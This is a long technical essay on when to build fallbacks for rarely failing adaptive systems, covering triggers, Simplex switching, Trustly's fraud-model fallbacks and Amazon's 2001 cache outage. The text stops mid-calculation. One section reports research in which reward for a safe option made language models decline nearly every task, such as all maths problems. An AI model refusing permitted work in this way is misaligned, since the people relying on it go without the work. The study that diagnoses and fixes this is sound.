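# Deciding how much to invest in fallbacks for adaptive systems that fail rarely but at high cost

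## The choice between a prepared fallback and improvised repair

An adaptive system changes its own behaviour while it operates, through a feedback loop or a learned model. Cloud services, payment networks, factories and driverless cars all depend on such systems. When a system fails rarely but at high cost, its operator has to decide in advance how much to spend on dealing with that risk. Engineers can build a fallback, which is a different and usually simpler way to do the job or stop safely. The operator can also leave staff to work out a repair when the system fails, or spend the money on making it fail less often.

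### Two adaptive systems

*Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) describes the usual design as a managed part, which does the work that users want, and a managing part, which runs a feedback loop. The managing part monitors the managed part, analyses the measurements, selects a change and carries it out. The loop is meant to keep a service running under changing conditions with as little human intervention as possible.

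An autoscaler, for example, adds servers when demand rises and removes them when demand falls, following a rule that an engineer wrote. *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) quotes a practitioner whose rule adds capacity whenever any job is waiting in a queue and removes it when the queue is empty.

A learned model that scores payments for fraud adapts in another way. A training program derives the model's rule from past payments that people have marked as honest or fraudulent, and retraining on newer payments changes that rule. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar and Garcia (2024) interviewed machine-learning engineers and found retraining schedules that ranged from hourly to every few months. None of the engineers reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval. Each retraining produces a model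 that has never handled live payments.

The autoscaler and the fraud model are both primary systems: they do the work when nothing has gone wrong.

### Three kinds of failure

An adaptive system can become unavailable, produce wrong output that nobody notices, or take a harmful action. A fallback that handles one of these failures well may be useless against another.

An unavailable system returns nothing. For example, an autoscaler crashes and the number of servers stays where it was, or a fraud model stops replying and payments queue up. The failure is fairly easy to detect because the reply is missing, and the fallback mainly has to supply a substitute, such as a fixed number of servers large enough for the usual peak or a short list of hand-written rules about amounts and countries. The substitute is normally worse than the original, and engineers call the reduced service a degraded mode.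 Ewerlof, in *Fallback*, describes a news site whose cache normally kept each page for at most five minutes. When the servers behind the cache failed, it kept serving the old pages. When the separate paywall service failed, the cache let everyone read the paid articles for free, because the company preferred losing some revenue to showing an error page.

Silently wrong output is harder to deal with because the system keeps replying on time. A fraud model can go on returning scores long after a change in the incoming data has made them worthless. AWS's *Challenges with distributed systems* warns that engineers cannot always know whether something in such a system has failed. With learned models, the uncertainty can last for weeks. One engineer told Shankar and Garcia that feedback on live predictions came at least two weeks late, if it came at all. During those weeks, nothing triggers the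 fallback. The operator therefore first needs an independent check, such as an alarm on sudden shifts in the share of declined payments or a small daily sample labeled by hand. The fallback must also not use the same faulty data.

Some failures are harmful actions. An autoscaler can remove servers that are still carrying traffic or rent far too many, and a fraud system can freeze honest customers' accounts. One practitioner in the survey by Weyns and colleagues described autoscaling bugs that raised users' infrastructure bills. Another warned that a series of automatic actions, each acceptable on its own, can cause an outage worse than the original fault. A second way of computing fraud scores does not unfreeze a customer's account. Engineers can prepare for harmful actions with a limit that blocks them beforehand (such as a maximum number of servers or human approval for every freeze), a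 way to stop the system, and a way to undo what it did, though some actions cannot be undone. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) advises engineers to identify irreversible side effects before they enable a change, and to apply stricter controls to them.

A single incident can pass through all three kinds. A faulty sensor reports low demand, the autoscaler removes servers in response, and the site goes down. A fallback triggered only by the outage may start after most of the harm has happened.

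### Retry, failover, fallback and rollback

AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* distinguishes three responses to a failure. A retry performs the failed activity again, failover performs it against a different copy of the same system, and fallback uses a different mechanism to achieve the same result. In its example of a fallback, airport staff write flights on whiteboards when the display boards go out. The whiteboards are hard to read, hard to keep current and open to human error, but the airport still needs them.

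Retries are cheap and can be very effective. Suppose a service fails one call in a hundred and the caller retries each failed call once. Ghadge (2024), in *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems*, calculates that the service now appears to fail one call in ten thousand:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

One retry raises the availability a caller sees from 99% to 99.99%, but only if the second attempt fails independently of the first, and often it does not. The AWS engineer Brooker (2022) points out in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that overload frequently triggers retries, which add to the overload.

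Failover to a spare copy helps when a machine breaks, but a second copy of a faulty fraud model returns the same wrong score. A fallback can still work in that case because it uses a different method. Ewerlof also recommends updating the primary system and the fallback on separate release schedules, so that a bad update to the primary does not also reach the fallback and cause a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both.

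Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a model, its code or its configuration. It suits failures caused by a recent change, but helps much less when the world has changed. Last month's fraud model, for example, will do no better against a trick that criminals invented this week, and may do worse. Rollback also takes more work in a system that learns than in ordinary software. *Foundational Design Principles and Patterns for Building Robust and Adaptive GenAI-Native Systems* (2025) recommends that designers provide ways to revert or unlearn new competencies as well as undo actions. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* lists what a complete recovery may have to restore, including the earlier configuration, tool versions and any stored memory that the update altered. If the system has already written to other organisations' systems, the operator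 may also need compensating transactions, such as a refund for a wrong charge. The paper concludes that rollback should be a tested procedure, not an informal instruction to put the old version back.

### The options that compete for the same engineers

Besides these technical responses, organizations can use manual intervention, in which staff diagnose and repair the failure themselves, with or without a rehearsed procedure. An ad hoc fix is a manual repair improvised for one incident. Whether the repair is rehearsed or improvised, the loss depends heavily on the time to mitigate, which runs from the start of an incident until staff contain its effects.

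An operator with a limited number of engineers has roughly five ways to use them, and the costs fall at different times.

| Option | Cost before any failure | Cost when the failure comes |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger primary system | Engineering work, better components | The full loss, but less often |
| Fallback | Construction, testing and upkeep | Degraded mode, or the full loss if the fallback does not work |
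| Rehearsed manual intervention | Written procedures, drills, staff on call | The loss until staff complete the procedure |
| Improvised repair | Little beyond keeping capable staff | The loss until staff find both a cause and a fix |
| Accepting the loss | None | The full loss |

Operators combine these options, but the options compete for engineers' time. AWS strongly prefers to strengthen the primary system. It advises against almost all fallbacks and would rather have a team choose a more reliable database than write code that switches between two. It also accepts some losses. If an ordinary program on a single computer runs out of memory, AWS usually lets the program crash, because the computer is probably about to fail anyway.

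Ewerlof gives a counterexample. An online shop sold expensive goods in small numbers and could not afford to lose an order, but its website was available less than 98% of the time. The shop collected customers' contact details as early as it could, and when the site failed, staff phoned the customers and took their orders by hand. By his account, customers could then place orders close to 100% of the time. He gives no count of orders or failures, so the figure is an engineer's recollection rather than a measurement, but the reasoning is sound for a business with few, valuable orders. Although people made the calls, they were a prepared fallback because the shop had chosen the method and collected the numbers in advance.

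No fallback removes the risk entirely. Its trigger will detect only some of the relevant failures in time, and that share is called its coverage. When the trigger fires, the fallback may not work, and the chance of this is its probability of failure on demand. The trigger can also fire when the primary system is working acceptably. This is called a spurious activation, and it puts customers into degraded mode unnecessarily.

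### What operators rely on in practice

The survey by Weyns and colleagues is a historical baseline. They invited 355 practitioners between November 2020 and July 2022, and 184 responded, of whom 100 had worked on concrete self-adaptive systems. Slightly more than half of those 100 said they faced risks at least sometimes when engineering such systems.

When asked how they made sure they could trust what they had built, the practitioners gave 91 usable answers. Extensive testing came up 58 times, runtime monitoring and alerting 27 times, and human supervision 22 times. Mitigation strategies, the category that included automatic rollback, came up 3 times.

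These numbers count mentions in free text, and the question gave testing and human supervision as examples, which must have raised the counts for both. Elsewhere in the same survey, respondents described hard-coded limits that switch a system into an emergency mode, and scripts that redeploy the previous version when a new one fails, so more than three of them probably had some kind of fallback. Still, the question suggested neither monitoring nor mitigation, and monitoring came up nine times as often. When asked about trust, the practitioners readily thought of ways to prevent or notice a failure, but seldom of what would happen after one.

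Many of them presumably relied on a person next. When asked how automated their systems were, 47 of the 100 respondents reported a mixture of full and partial automation, 31 reported partial automation and 19 reported full automation. One of the remaining three wrote "fully-automated till first incident." It is unclear from this answer whether the staff who took over had a procedure to follow.

In a newer survey on a related subject, *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps using software tools. Among 86 agent systems in live or pilot use, 74% depended mainly on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The sample probably over-represents the researchers' professional networks, and they warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates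 of prevalence. Even so, the reliance on people matches the older survey. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) also still treats human involvement as essential, partly because people can correct the system's errors.

It is less clear whether those people are ready. In 2026, ISACA, an association for professionals in IT audit, governance and security, surveyed more than 3,400 such professionals. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (ISACA, 2026) reports that 56% did not know how long their organisation would need to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether it had a documented process for shutting down or overriding one. An early release of results from ISACA (2026) adds that 32% believed they could halt a system within an hour. Only 12% reported a documented process that their organisation also tests regularly,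 which ISACA (2026) singles out as a sign of poor readiness. Auditors and security staff may not know what the operating engineers have prepared, so "do not know" is weaker evidence than "no", although a shutdown process is of little use in an incident if the security staff have never heard of it.

### Why rarity makes the choice hard

A fallback costs money every year because engineers have to build it, test it and adjust it whenever the primary system changes. It helps only when the primary system fails, and AWS notes that the conditions that trigger a fallback may not arise for months or even years. If a failure happens once in ten years on average, then in about nine years out of ten the fallback will cost money and provide no benefit.

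Work on the primary system doesn't have this problem, because every request uses it and an improvement can show within days. Pan and colleagues found that 80% of practitioners named higher productivity as a reason for building agents, while 12% named risk mitigation. Teams could measure productivity by comparing completion times, but they needed a long period of validation to measure a reduction in risk. Those answers do not concern fallback budgets, but a manager who has to defend one faces the same difficulty in measuring the benefit.

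A year without a failure looks the same whether the fallback works, broke months ago or never existed. Ewerlof warns that rarely used automation is tested less often and can create false confidence. Staff who would have to improvise a repair also get no practice during a year without failures.

To judge whether a fallback is worth the money, an operator has to look beyond its own recent experience with it, because three years of records will most likely contain no example of a failure that comes once in ten years. It can consult incident records, which describe the causes, effects and repairs of past failures, and count near misses, events that could have caused serious loss but did not. It can then compare both with exposure, the hours, miles or requests over which they occurred, to estimate a yearly failure rate. The fallback saves more than it costs if that rate is above the break-even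 failure rate.

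## How a fallback detects failure, takes over and hands back control

A fallback has four parts. The trigger detects that the primary system is failing, the switch takes control away from it, the degraded mode does a reduced version of its work, and the return procedure gives control back once the primary system works again.

### The trigger

A trigger needs a measurement that changes when the primary system fails, a threshold for that measurement, and enough time left to act. A timer on each request is enough to detect a missing reply. To detect wrong output or harmful actions, engineers have to find a signal that tracks the harm itself, then collect enough examples of failure to set a threshold.

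A fallback may miss hazards if its trigger relies on a signal that is convenient to measure but doesn't track the danger. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, simulated a robot arm that carries objects near charged battery cells. A conductive object can short-circuit a cell when it comes close to both terminals at once, even without touching them. One trigger they tested reacted only to physical contact, so it missed the two-thirds of hazardous events in that test that involved no contact with anything. It still overrode 9.7% of the robot's actions. With the trigger, the robot failed 17 tasks that it had completed without it and completed only two that it had previously failed, while the hazard rate stayed the same.

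Even a well-chosen signal has to be accurate. A better trigger in the same study measured the distance to each terminal. With exact measurements, the hazard rate was 1.6%, compared with 26.9% when the robot had no safety filter. When the researchers added random errors in the object's size, typically around 10 mm, the rate rose to 12.0%. Underestimating an object's size makes every distance look safer than it is.

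A threshold can also become wrong when conditions change. *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the example of a car that checks whether it is keeping a safe distance. The calculation depends on how hard the car can brake, which differs between dry roads, wet roads and snow. With a single value, the car keeps either too much distance in good weather or too little in bad weather. Fraunhofer recommends adjusting the threshold to the conditions, using rules that engineers have written and checked beforehand. This makes the trigger more complicated and dependent on a road-condition sensor that can itself be wrong.

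### Missed failures and spurious activations

A more sensitive trigger catches more failures but also activates the fallback more often when nothing is wrong. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, measured this trade-off in a simulated electricity network. The primary system is a model that controls generators, batteries and transformers. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The fallback is a conventional optimisation program that calculates the cheapest action for the current moment within the network's limits.

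To build the trigger, Zhang trained several versions of the component that predicts how well an action will turn out. When their predictions disagree by more than a set threshold, the optimisation program takes over, because the model is probably in conditions that its training did not cover. To set the threshold, Zhang gathered situations in which the model did much worse than a reference controller and recorded the disagreement in each. Zhang then chose what fraction of these situations the trigger could miss, and set the threshold so that the disagreement fell below it in that fraction.

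With a tolerance of 10%, the fallback ran in 75.8% of held-out episodes, simulated runs that Zhang had kept out of training and threshold-setting. It removed 94.0% of the critical constraint-cost gap, the model's excess violations of voltage and loading limits compared with the reference controller. With a tolerance of 20%, the fallback ran in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the gap, so the remaining gap doubled from 6% to 12%. Which setting is better depends on the cost of a violation and the cost of running in degraded mode. Much of the evaluation used deliberately abnormal conditions, such as surges in demand and false sensor readings, so the fallback would probably run less often in ordinary use.

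Zhang also compared this trigger with four standard novelty detectors, which measure how far an input lies from the training data. They were almost as good at recognising unusual episodes, scoring between 0.967 and 0.977 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, against 0.986 for the best version of Zhang's trigger. But their scores were a poor guide to which unusual episodes were harmful. An unusually quiet holiday, for example, may look nothing like the training data and still cause no trouble. The rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61 for Zhang's trigger and slightly negative for all the novelty detectors.

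For a system that fails rarely, even a small rate of false alarms produces mostly spurious activations. When Zhang's best trigger was sensitive enough to catch 95% of unusual episodes, it also flagged about 5.8% of normal ones. Suppose that only 10 episodes in 10,000 are unusual. The trigger would catch nine or ten of them and flag 579 of the 9,990 normal episodes:

0.058 × 9,990 ≈ 579

About 98% of the fallback's activations would be spurious. That may be acceptable if the degraded mode causes little disruption, but not if every activation stops a factory. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) requires developers to report both the collision rate and how often the fallback runs, because a robot that stops constantly will have few collisions but get little done.

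### Models that learn when to fall back

In some designs, the model itself learns when to give up, for example by answering "I don't know" or undoing its changes, instead of relying on a separate trigger. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies training that gives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and a value c between 0 and 1 for choosing a safe option.

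If c is 0.4, the model should make an attempt only when its chance of success is above 40%. Early in training it rarely succeeds, so the safe option earns more reward in almost every case. The model then makes fewer attempts and has fewer successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that as one choice approaches 100% probability, the learning signal shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the others. A model that almost always falls back therefore has almost no way to learn to make more attempts.

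This collapse occurred in three settings under standard training methods. A small maze-solving network (not a language model) always went to the safe square at every tested value of c from 0.3 upwards, but almost never did at 0.1. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, declined every mathematics problem in its training set when c was 0.4. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a somewhat larger one, always took the safe option in the game Minesweeper when c was 0.5. Its error rate and success rate there were both zero, so an operator who monitored only errors would have seen no sign of a problem.

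Arora and colleagues changed the training objective to

(1 − c) log p(success) + c log(1 − p(error))

As the probability of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt problems. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting of a 4-billion-parameter model reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. In Minesweeper, the new method with c at 0.5 had a success rate of 77.4%, compared with 67.4% for training that gave no credit for the safe option. The experiments did not include coding agents or long tasks, where a safe option such as undoing earlier changes is harder to carry out. The model in these designs also judges its own reliability, so an error in its judgment can disable both the trigger and the primary system.

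### The switch

The switch must be able to overrule the primary system, have up-to-date information about the work in progress, and leave the fallback enough time to act. In a payment service, the switch may be a few lines of code that send the request to another model. In a moving machine, it must also calculate how much time remains, because a fallback that takes control one metre from a wall cannot prevent the crash.

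Lui Sha described a general solution, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines the safety of a simple controller with the features of a complex one (Crenshaw, 2008). The complex controller normally runs the machine and may contain parts that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network. The simple controller performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over under a known set of conditions. A decision module monitors the machine and chooses which controller runs it.

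*Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft has a complex controller for normal flight and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) sets out the conditions for switching. A state describes the machine at one moment, including details such as its position and speed. Admissible states satisfy all the safety constraints. Some admissible states are also recoverable, which means that if the simple controller takes over in one of them, every later state will also be recoverable. The decision module has to switch to the simple controller before the machine leaves the recoverable set, even if nothing unsafe has happened yet.

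Consider a driverless vehicle that approaches a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres

At 8 metres from the wall, the vehicle has not hit anything, so its state is admissible, but it is no longer recoverable because even full braking will not stop it in time. If the decision module checks the state every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle travels a metre between checks. A vehicle that passes one check at 10.5 metres will be at 9.5 metres by the next, so the module must switch at 11 metres or earlier. Engineers usually allow for this by shrinking the recoverable set by a margin based on the fastest possible change in the state and the time between checks. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the stopping distance doubles to 20 metres, and a margin calculated for a dry road will be too small.

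With more variables, the boundary is harder to calculate. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a construction in which the recoverable states form an ellipsoid,

xᵀPx < 1

where x lists the measured variables and P is a matrix that engineers calculate together with the simple controller. The decision module then only has to calculate one number and compare it with 1. Another method predicts every state that the machine could reach if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the simple controller then took over. If any of those states is inadmissible, the complex controller does not get the extra interval.

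Switching early takes the better controller out of use in situations that it would have handled safely. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes several extensions of Simplex that predict reachable states to make the design less conservative. Engineers can also avoid a full switch. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes Simplex from shielding, in which a filter rejects or modifies individual unsafe actions and leaves the learned controller in charge. It also notes that the simple controller in Simplex only has to keep the machine safe and does not have to do the complex controller's job.

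Verifying a fallback takes a lot of work, and engineers disagree about how much is needed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school of thought, which requires extensive verification of the simple controller, the monitor and the switching logic because nobody can verify the complex controller to current certification standards. Its example of a simple controller is an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground by performing a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. Another school makes no assumptions about the backup. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft even though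 the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Safety then depends on the checks, which must be correct and must finish before each command takes effect.

The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If that controller and its backup run on the same computer, a computer failure disables both.

### Systems without a verified safe region

Simplex works for the vehicle because engineers can measure its state, calculate how that state will change and agree on what counts as a crash. Many AI systems meet none of these conditions.

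*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) tries to apply the robotics approach to conversation. One model proposes a reply, and an observer model checks it against a set of written constraints. If the reply fails the check, the system blocks it, generates another or redirects the conversation. The paper uses this design for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. It states that the design offers no absolute formal guarantee, because the system cannot be certain of the state of the conversation and because social norms are hard to turn into precise tests. The same reply can help one person and harm another. A conversation can also become harmful gradually even though each reply looks acceptable, so there may be no clear point at which to switch to the fallback.

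A fraud model has a similar problem, because no equation predicts what criminals will try next. The operator can test a fallback on past payments and estimate how much fraud it would have missed, but cannot prove that losses will stay within a limit. The fallback's probability of failure on demand is therefore an estimate that depends on the test data.

Physical machines only partly avoid this difficulty. Zhong and colleagues, who work for a robotics company, rely on a braking manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance for every permitted state of the robot. Their safety guarantee excludes unmodelled loads and sensor blind spots. The proof covers a model of the robot, so the real robot is safe only if the model is conservative enough.

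### The degraded mode at a payment company

A degraded mode needs inputs that remain available during the failure, enough computing capacity for the redirected work, and behavior that is acceptable for as long as the failure lasts. Trustly, which processes payments made directly from bank accounts, has described a multi-level fallback for its fraud checks.

The checks depend on Open Banking data, which banks supply to other companies. Trustly connects to more than 99% of financial institutions in the United States, and any of them can become unavailable. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes Trustly's plans for four failures: missing data, corrupted data, an unavailable model, and a model that responds too slowly.

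When a group of inputs is missing, Trustly sends the payment to a fallback model trained without those inputs. Its engineers can measure this model's accuracy before anything fails. They argue that if they made the main model more tolerant of missing inputs instead, its loss of accuracy in an outage would be hard to predict. The fallback method depends on a person or monitoring program noticing that the data are bad.

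A company that wanted a model for every possible combination of missing groups would need a great many. Polleti and colleagues put the maximum for N groups at N!, but this is wrong in general. Each group is either available or missing, so the number of non-empty combinations is

2ᴺ − 1

The main model uses the one combination that contains all the groups, which leaves 2ᴺ − 2 fallback models. With three groups, 2ᴺ − 2 and N! both equal six, the number in the paper's example, which may explain the mistake. With ten groups, the correct number is 1,022, while 10! is 3,628,800.

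Even 1,022 models are too many to retrain and monitor. Polleti and colleagues advise engineers to compare the candidates in advance and drop those that add nothing. If a model that uses only group C is as good as one that uses B and C, engineers need to keep only the C model. At minimum, N models that use one group each would cover every outage that leaves at least one group available, though less accurately.

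When the data are fine but the main model replies slowly, Trustly retries it, which can leave no time for a fallback. If the customer's application waits 300 milliseconds for an answer and each attempt has a limit of 100 milliseconds, three failed attempts use all the available time. Trustly's engineers could run the fallback models in parallel with the main one so that a score is always ready, but this would duplicate the whole workload to help a few payments. They suggest doing it only for large payments, where a missed fraud costs more.

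If none of these models can answer, a small model embedded in the application makes the decision. It uses fewer inputs and little memory, and it works as long as the main application server is running.

Polleti and colleagues report how much accuracy each level loses, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags, and the area summarises performance on both over all possible thresholds. The worst of the models trained without a group of inputs had an area about 9% smaller than the main model's, and the embedded model's was 58% smaller. The researchers do not state whether these are relative losses or percentage points, and they do not convert them into money lost to fraud.

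Less than 0.00001% of the total payment volume reached the embedded model. If traffic were spread evenly over the year, that would be about three seconds of operation. A single five-minute outage of all the other models would exceed it nearly a hundred times over, so Trustly seems to have had no serious complete outage while it was measuring. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often one will happen. Polleti and colleagues give no such share for the models with the 9% loss. Those models probably handle far more payments, and their total cost may be higher.

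### Choosing a safe action

Cao and colleagues tested whether stopping, the obvious degraded mode for a machine, is a good choice for the battery-recycling robot. Each time the trigger rejected an action, the robot held still, retreated from the terminals, or made a smaller correction that stayed closer to its original plan. They compared these options over matched sets of 192 simulated runs. The results below are for a trigger that reacts when the object is about to come near both terminals.

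| Response to a rejected action | Tasks completed | Runs with a hazard | Actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | none |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Smallest calculated correction | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| First acceptable action from a list | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Across the three triggers in the study, holding still reduced task completion by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with retreating, with no measurable gain in safety. Judging by the rejection rates, this seems to be because a robot that holds still remains next to the danger, where its learned controller probably keeps proposing much the same movement. Retreating changes the situation, and the controller can often finish the task afterward.

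The smaller corrections completed about as many tasks as retreating but left far more hazards, because they kept the object near the edge of the forbidden area. Holding still was also worse than retreating when the researchers tried a different learned controller. All of these results come from a simulator, with no real batteries, and concern a hazard that depends on distance. Stopping may well be better where any movement is dangerous.

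A degraded mode also shifts burdens from some people to others. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) simulates a traffic system that switches from adaptive signals to a fixed plan with a pedestrian phase in every cycle. The median pedestrian wait fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while average vehicle delay rose by 6.0 seconds. The data are synthetic, but they show that an operator has to decide whose service the degraded mode should protect before calling it safe.

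### The return to normal

Handing back control requires evidence that the primary system works again, current information about what happened while the fallback was running, and either a rule that permits the change or a person who approves it. If control returns before the primary system is ready, the failure repeats, but any delay after that prolongs the degraded service.

Rapid switching between the main system and the fallback is a common risk. In Zhang's power network, the optimisation program takes over whenever disagreement reaches the threshold, and the learned model resumes as soon as disagreement falls below it. If disagreement hovers around the threshold, control can switch at every step. Engineers can prevent this with two thresholds. For example, the fallback might start when disagreement rises above 0.8 and end only after it has stayed below 0.5 for ten minutes. A wider gap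 between the thresholds keeps the system in degraded mode for longer.

Evidence of recovery is harder to gather, because a primary system that is not in control produces no live results. The operator can run it in shadow mode, where it calculates actions that nobody carries out. Mushkani recommends shadow trials before a system first goes into service, and an operator can use the same method before handing back control. Shadow mode will reveal crashes, missing data and absurd proposals. It cannot fully show how the world would have reacted to the proposed actions, so a cautious operator would hand back a small part of the work first.

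The primary system's information may also be out of date. A fraud model that has been offline for an hour must be updated with the payments the fallback approved, or it may miss a series of suspicious purchases from one account. Similarly, a robot may be in a position that its normal controller can't handle. Zhong and colleagues propose that the robot stop, reverse to the last position where it had an acceptable action, and search again for a plan. If that fails, it requests a human operator.

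Somebody also has to end the fallback. Mushkani's proposal limits it to four hours if an engineer on duty ordered it, 72 hours if a municipal controller did and 30 days if a civic board did. Each order also starts a review. The limits prevent a fallback from becoming permanent through neglect, but before the time runs out the operator still needs to check that the original fault has gone.

Google has used a learned controller on top of conventional equipment to cool its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that DeepMind and Google developed in 2016 to recommend settings for the cooling plant. Data-centre managers decided whether to follow the recommendations. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that Google had since given the algorithm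 direct control at several sites.

According to Cooling Post, Google's AI system for data centre cooling read thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose the actions that should use the least energy within safety constraints. The local control system checked the actions before carrying them out. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* adds that a person could take over if an action seemed too risky.

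This arrangement makes a handover easier in both directions. The local controls are always in use, so staff can fall back on conventional rules without starting up an idle system. The learned controller takes a new reading every five minutes, so it can presumably resume from the plant's actual condition after a period of conventional control. A five-minute cycle works because the plant responds slowly, but it would be too slow for a vehicle or a payment. These accounts date from the system's launch in 2018 and don't establish whether Google still controls its cooling this way.

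## When a fallback fails or makes the failure worse

A fallback can fail when it is needed, or turn a small failure into a much larger one. Jacob Gabrielson makes the strongest case against fallbacks in an AWS article on avoiding them. He argues that engineers cannot test them well and that, in Amazon's experience, they tend to make outages wider and longer.

### Gabrielson's argument

Gabrielson begins with a program on a single computer that requests memory. If the request fails, a second routine obtains memory another way, perhaps from slower disk storage. An engineer can easily simulate a failed request in a test, but it is much harder to reproduce a computer that has actually run out of memory just as the second routine starts. The second routine may fail too. If it works, the program runs slowly on a computer that was already short of memory, and other programs may be competing for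 the same disk.

A fallback can be too slow or inaccurate for everyday use and still be better than nothing for an hour. This partly answers Gabrielson, who asks why a program doesn't use its fallback all the time if the fallback is more dependable. But the fallback must have some drawback, and customers face it when something else has already gone wrong. Engineers should be able to name that drawback in advance and check that the system can bear it during a failure.

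Error handling can also add work that nobody planned for. A program may write a detailed log entry for every error, which is harmless while errors are rare. If every request starts to fail, the program may spend most of its time writing log entries, fill the disk and crash.

Fallbacks are harder to test when a service runs on many machines. With ten components that can each be working or broken, engineers would have 1,024 combinations to test. A fault in the fallback may stay hidden for years, and by the time it appears, the engineers who wrote the fallback will probably have forgotten how it works.

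### The outage of about 2001

Gabrielson's main evidence is an outage of Amazon's retail website in about 2001. The company had started showing an up-to-date shipping speed beside every product. The web servers got these speeds by querying a supply-chain database directly. Some pages listed 25 or more products, and the database could not keep up with the queries.

Engineers therefore gave each web server a cache, a separate program that stored recent answers. They designed each server to go back to querying the database if its cache stopped working.

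The arrangement worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and every web server queried the database directly. The database locked up under the load. The web servers' processes were all waiting for it, so they could not load any pages, including pages that customers could have used without a shipping speed. Amazon's warehouses depended on the same database and stopped worldwide until staff fixed the problem.

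Without the fallback, customers would have lost little more than the shipping speeds. The engineers had built the cache because the database could not handle the full load, and their fallback put that load back on it. The plan was reasonable for a single broken cache, which on a site with 100 web servers would send the database only 1% of the uncached traffic. If all 100 caches break, the database receives all of that traffic.

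Gabrielson does not explain why the caches failed together, how long the outage lasted or what it cost. He gives no count of fallbacks that worked, which engineers are less likely to remember. His claim that work on the primary system is usually more worthwhile rests on the company's experience, without measurements. The outage shows that a fallback can be worse than none, and the same kind of failure could happen in any system whose fallback uses a scarce shared resource.

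### What Amazon does instead

Besides strengthening the primary system, Amazon returns some errors to the program that made the request, which can try again later. AWS gives customers software with built-in retries.

Another method is to push data to the machines that need it before they ask. Programs on servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS) need signed credentials to prove their identity. AWS sends these credentials to every server in advance, and they remain valid for many hours. If the delivery system breaks, the servers keep using the credentials they have, and staff have those hours to repair it. A payment company could similarly copy its hand-written fraud rules to every payment server, so that no server has to fetch them during an outage.

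If a team needs two methods, Gabrielson recommends running both all the time. When both return an answer, the service might choose between them at random, so that engineers learn quickly if either has stopped working. He calls this failover, although the two methods still differ. Both methods need enough capacity for the normal workload, and either answer must be acceptable to customers on an ordinary day. A fraud team whose backup model is much less accurate would not want to use it for half of all payments.

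### Hidden faults and the time between tests

While a fallback is idle, a password may expire or a supplier may change the format of its data. Engineers of industrial safety systems estimate the effect of such hidden faults with a standard approximation:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ fault rate × test interval ÷ 2

A hidden fault is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, so on average it remains for half the interval before a test finds it. Suppose that hidden faults appear at a rate of 0.1 a year and engineers test the fallback once a year:

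0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.05

The fallback would fail in about one emergency in 20. With monthly tests, the interval is a twelfth of a year:

0.1 × 1/12 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.004

The fallback would now fail in about one emergency in 240. The approximation works only while the fault rate multiplied by the time between tests is small. If nobody tests the fallback for ten years, the chance that it has broken by then is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%.

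The calculation also assumes that each test finds every hidden fault and that staff repair it at once. Suppose instead that the monthly test can find only 80% of faults, and that nothing reveals the other 20% until a real emergency, once in ten years. Those faults appear at a rate of 0.02 a year, and their contribution is

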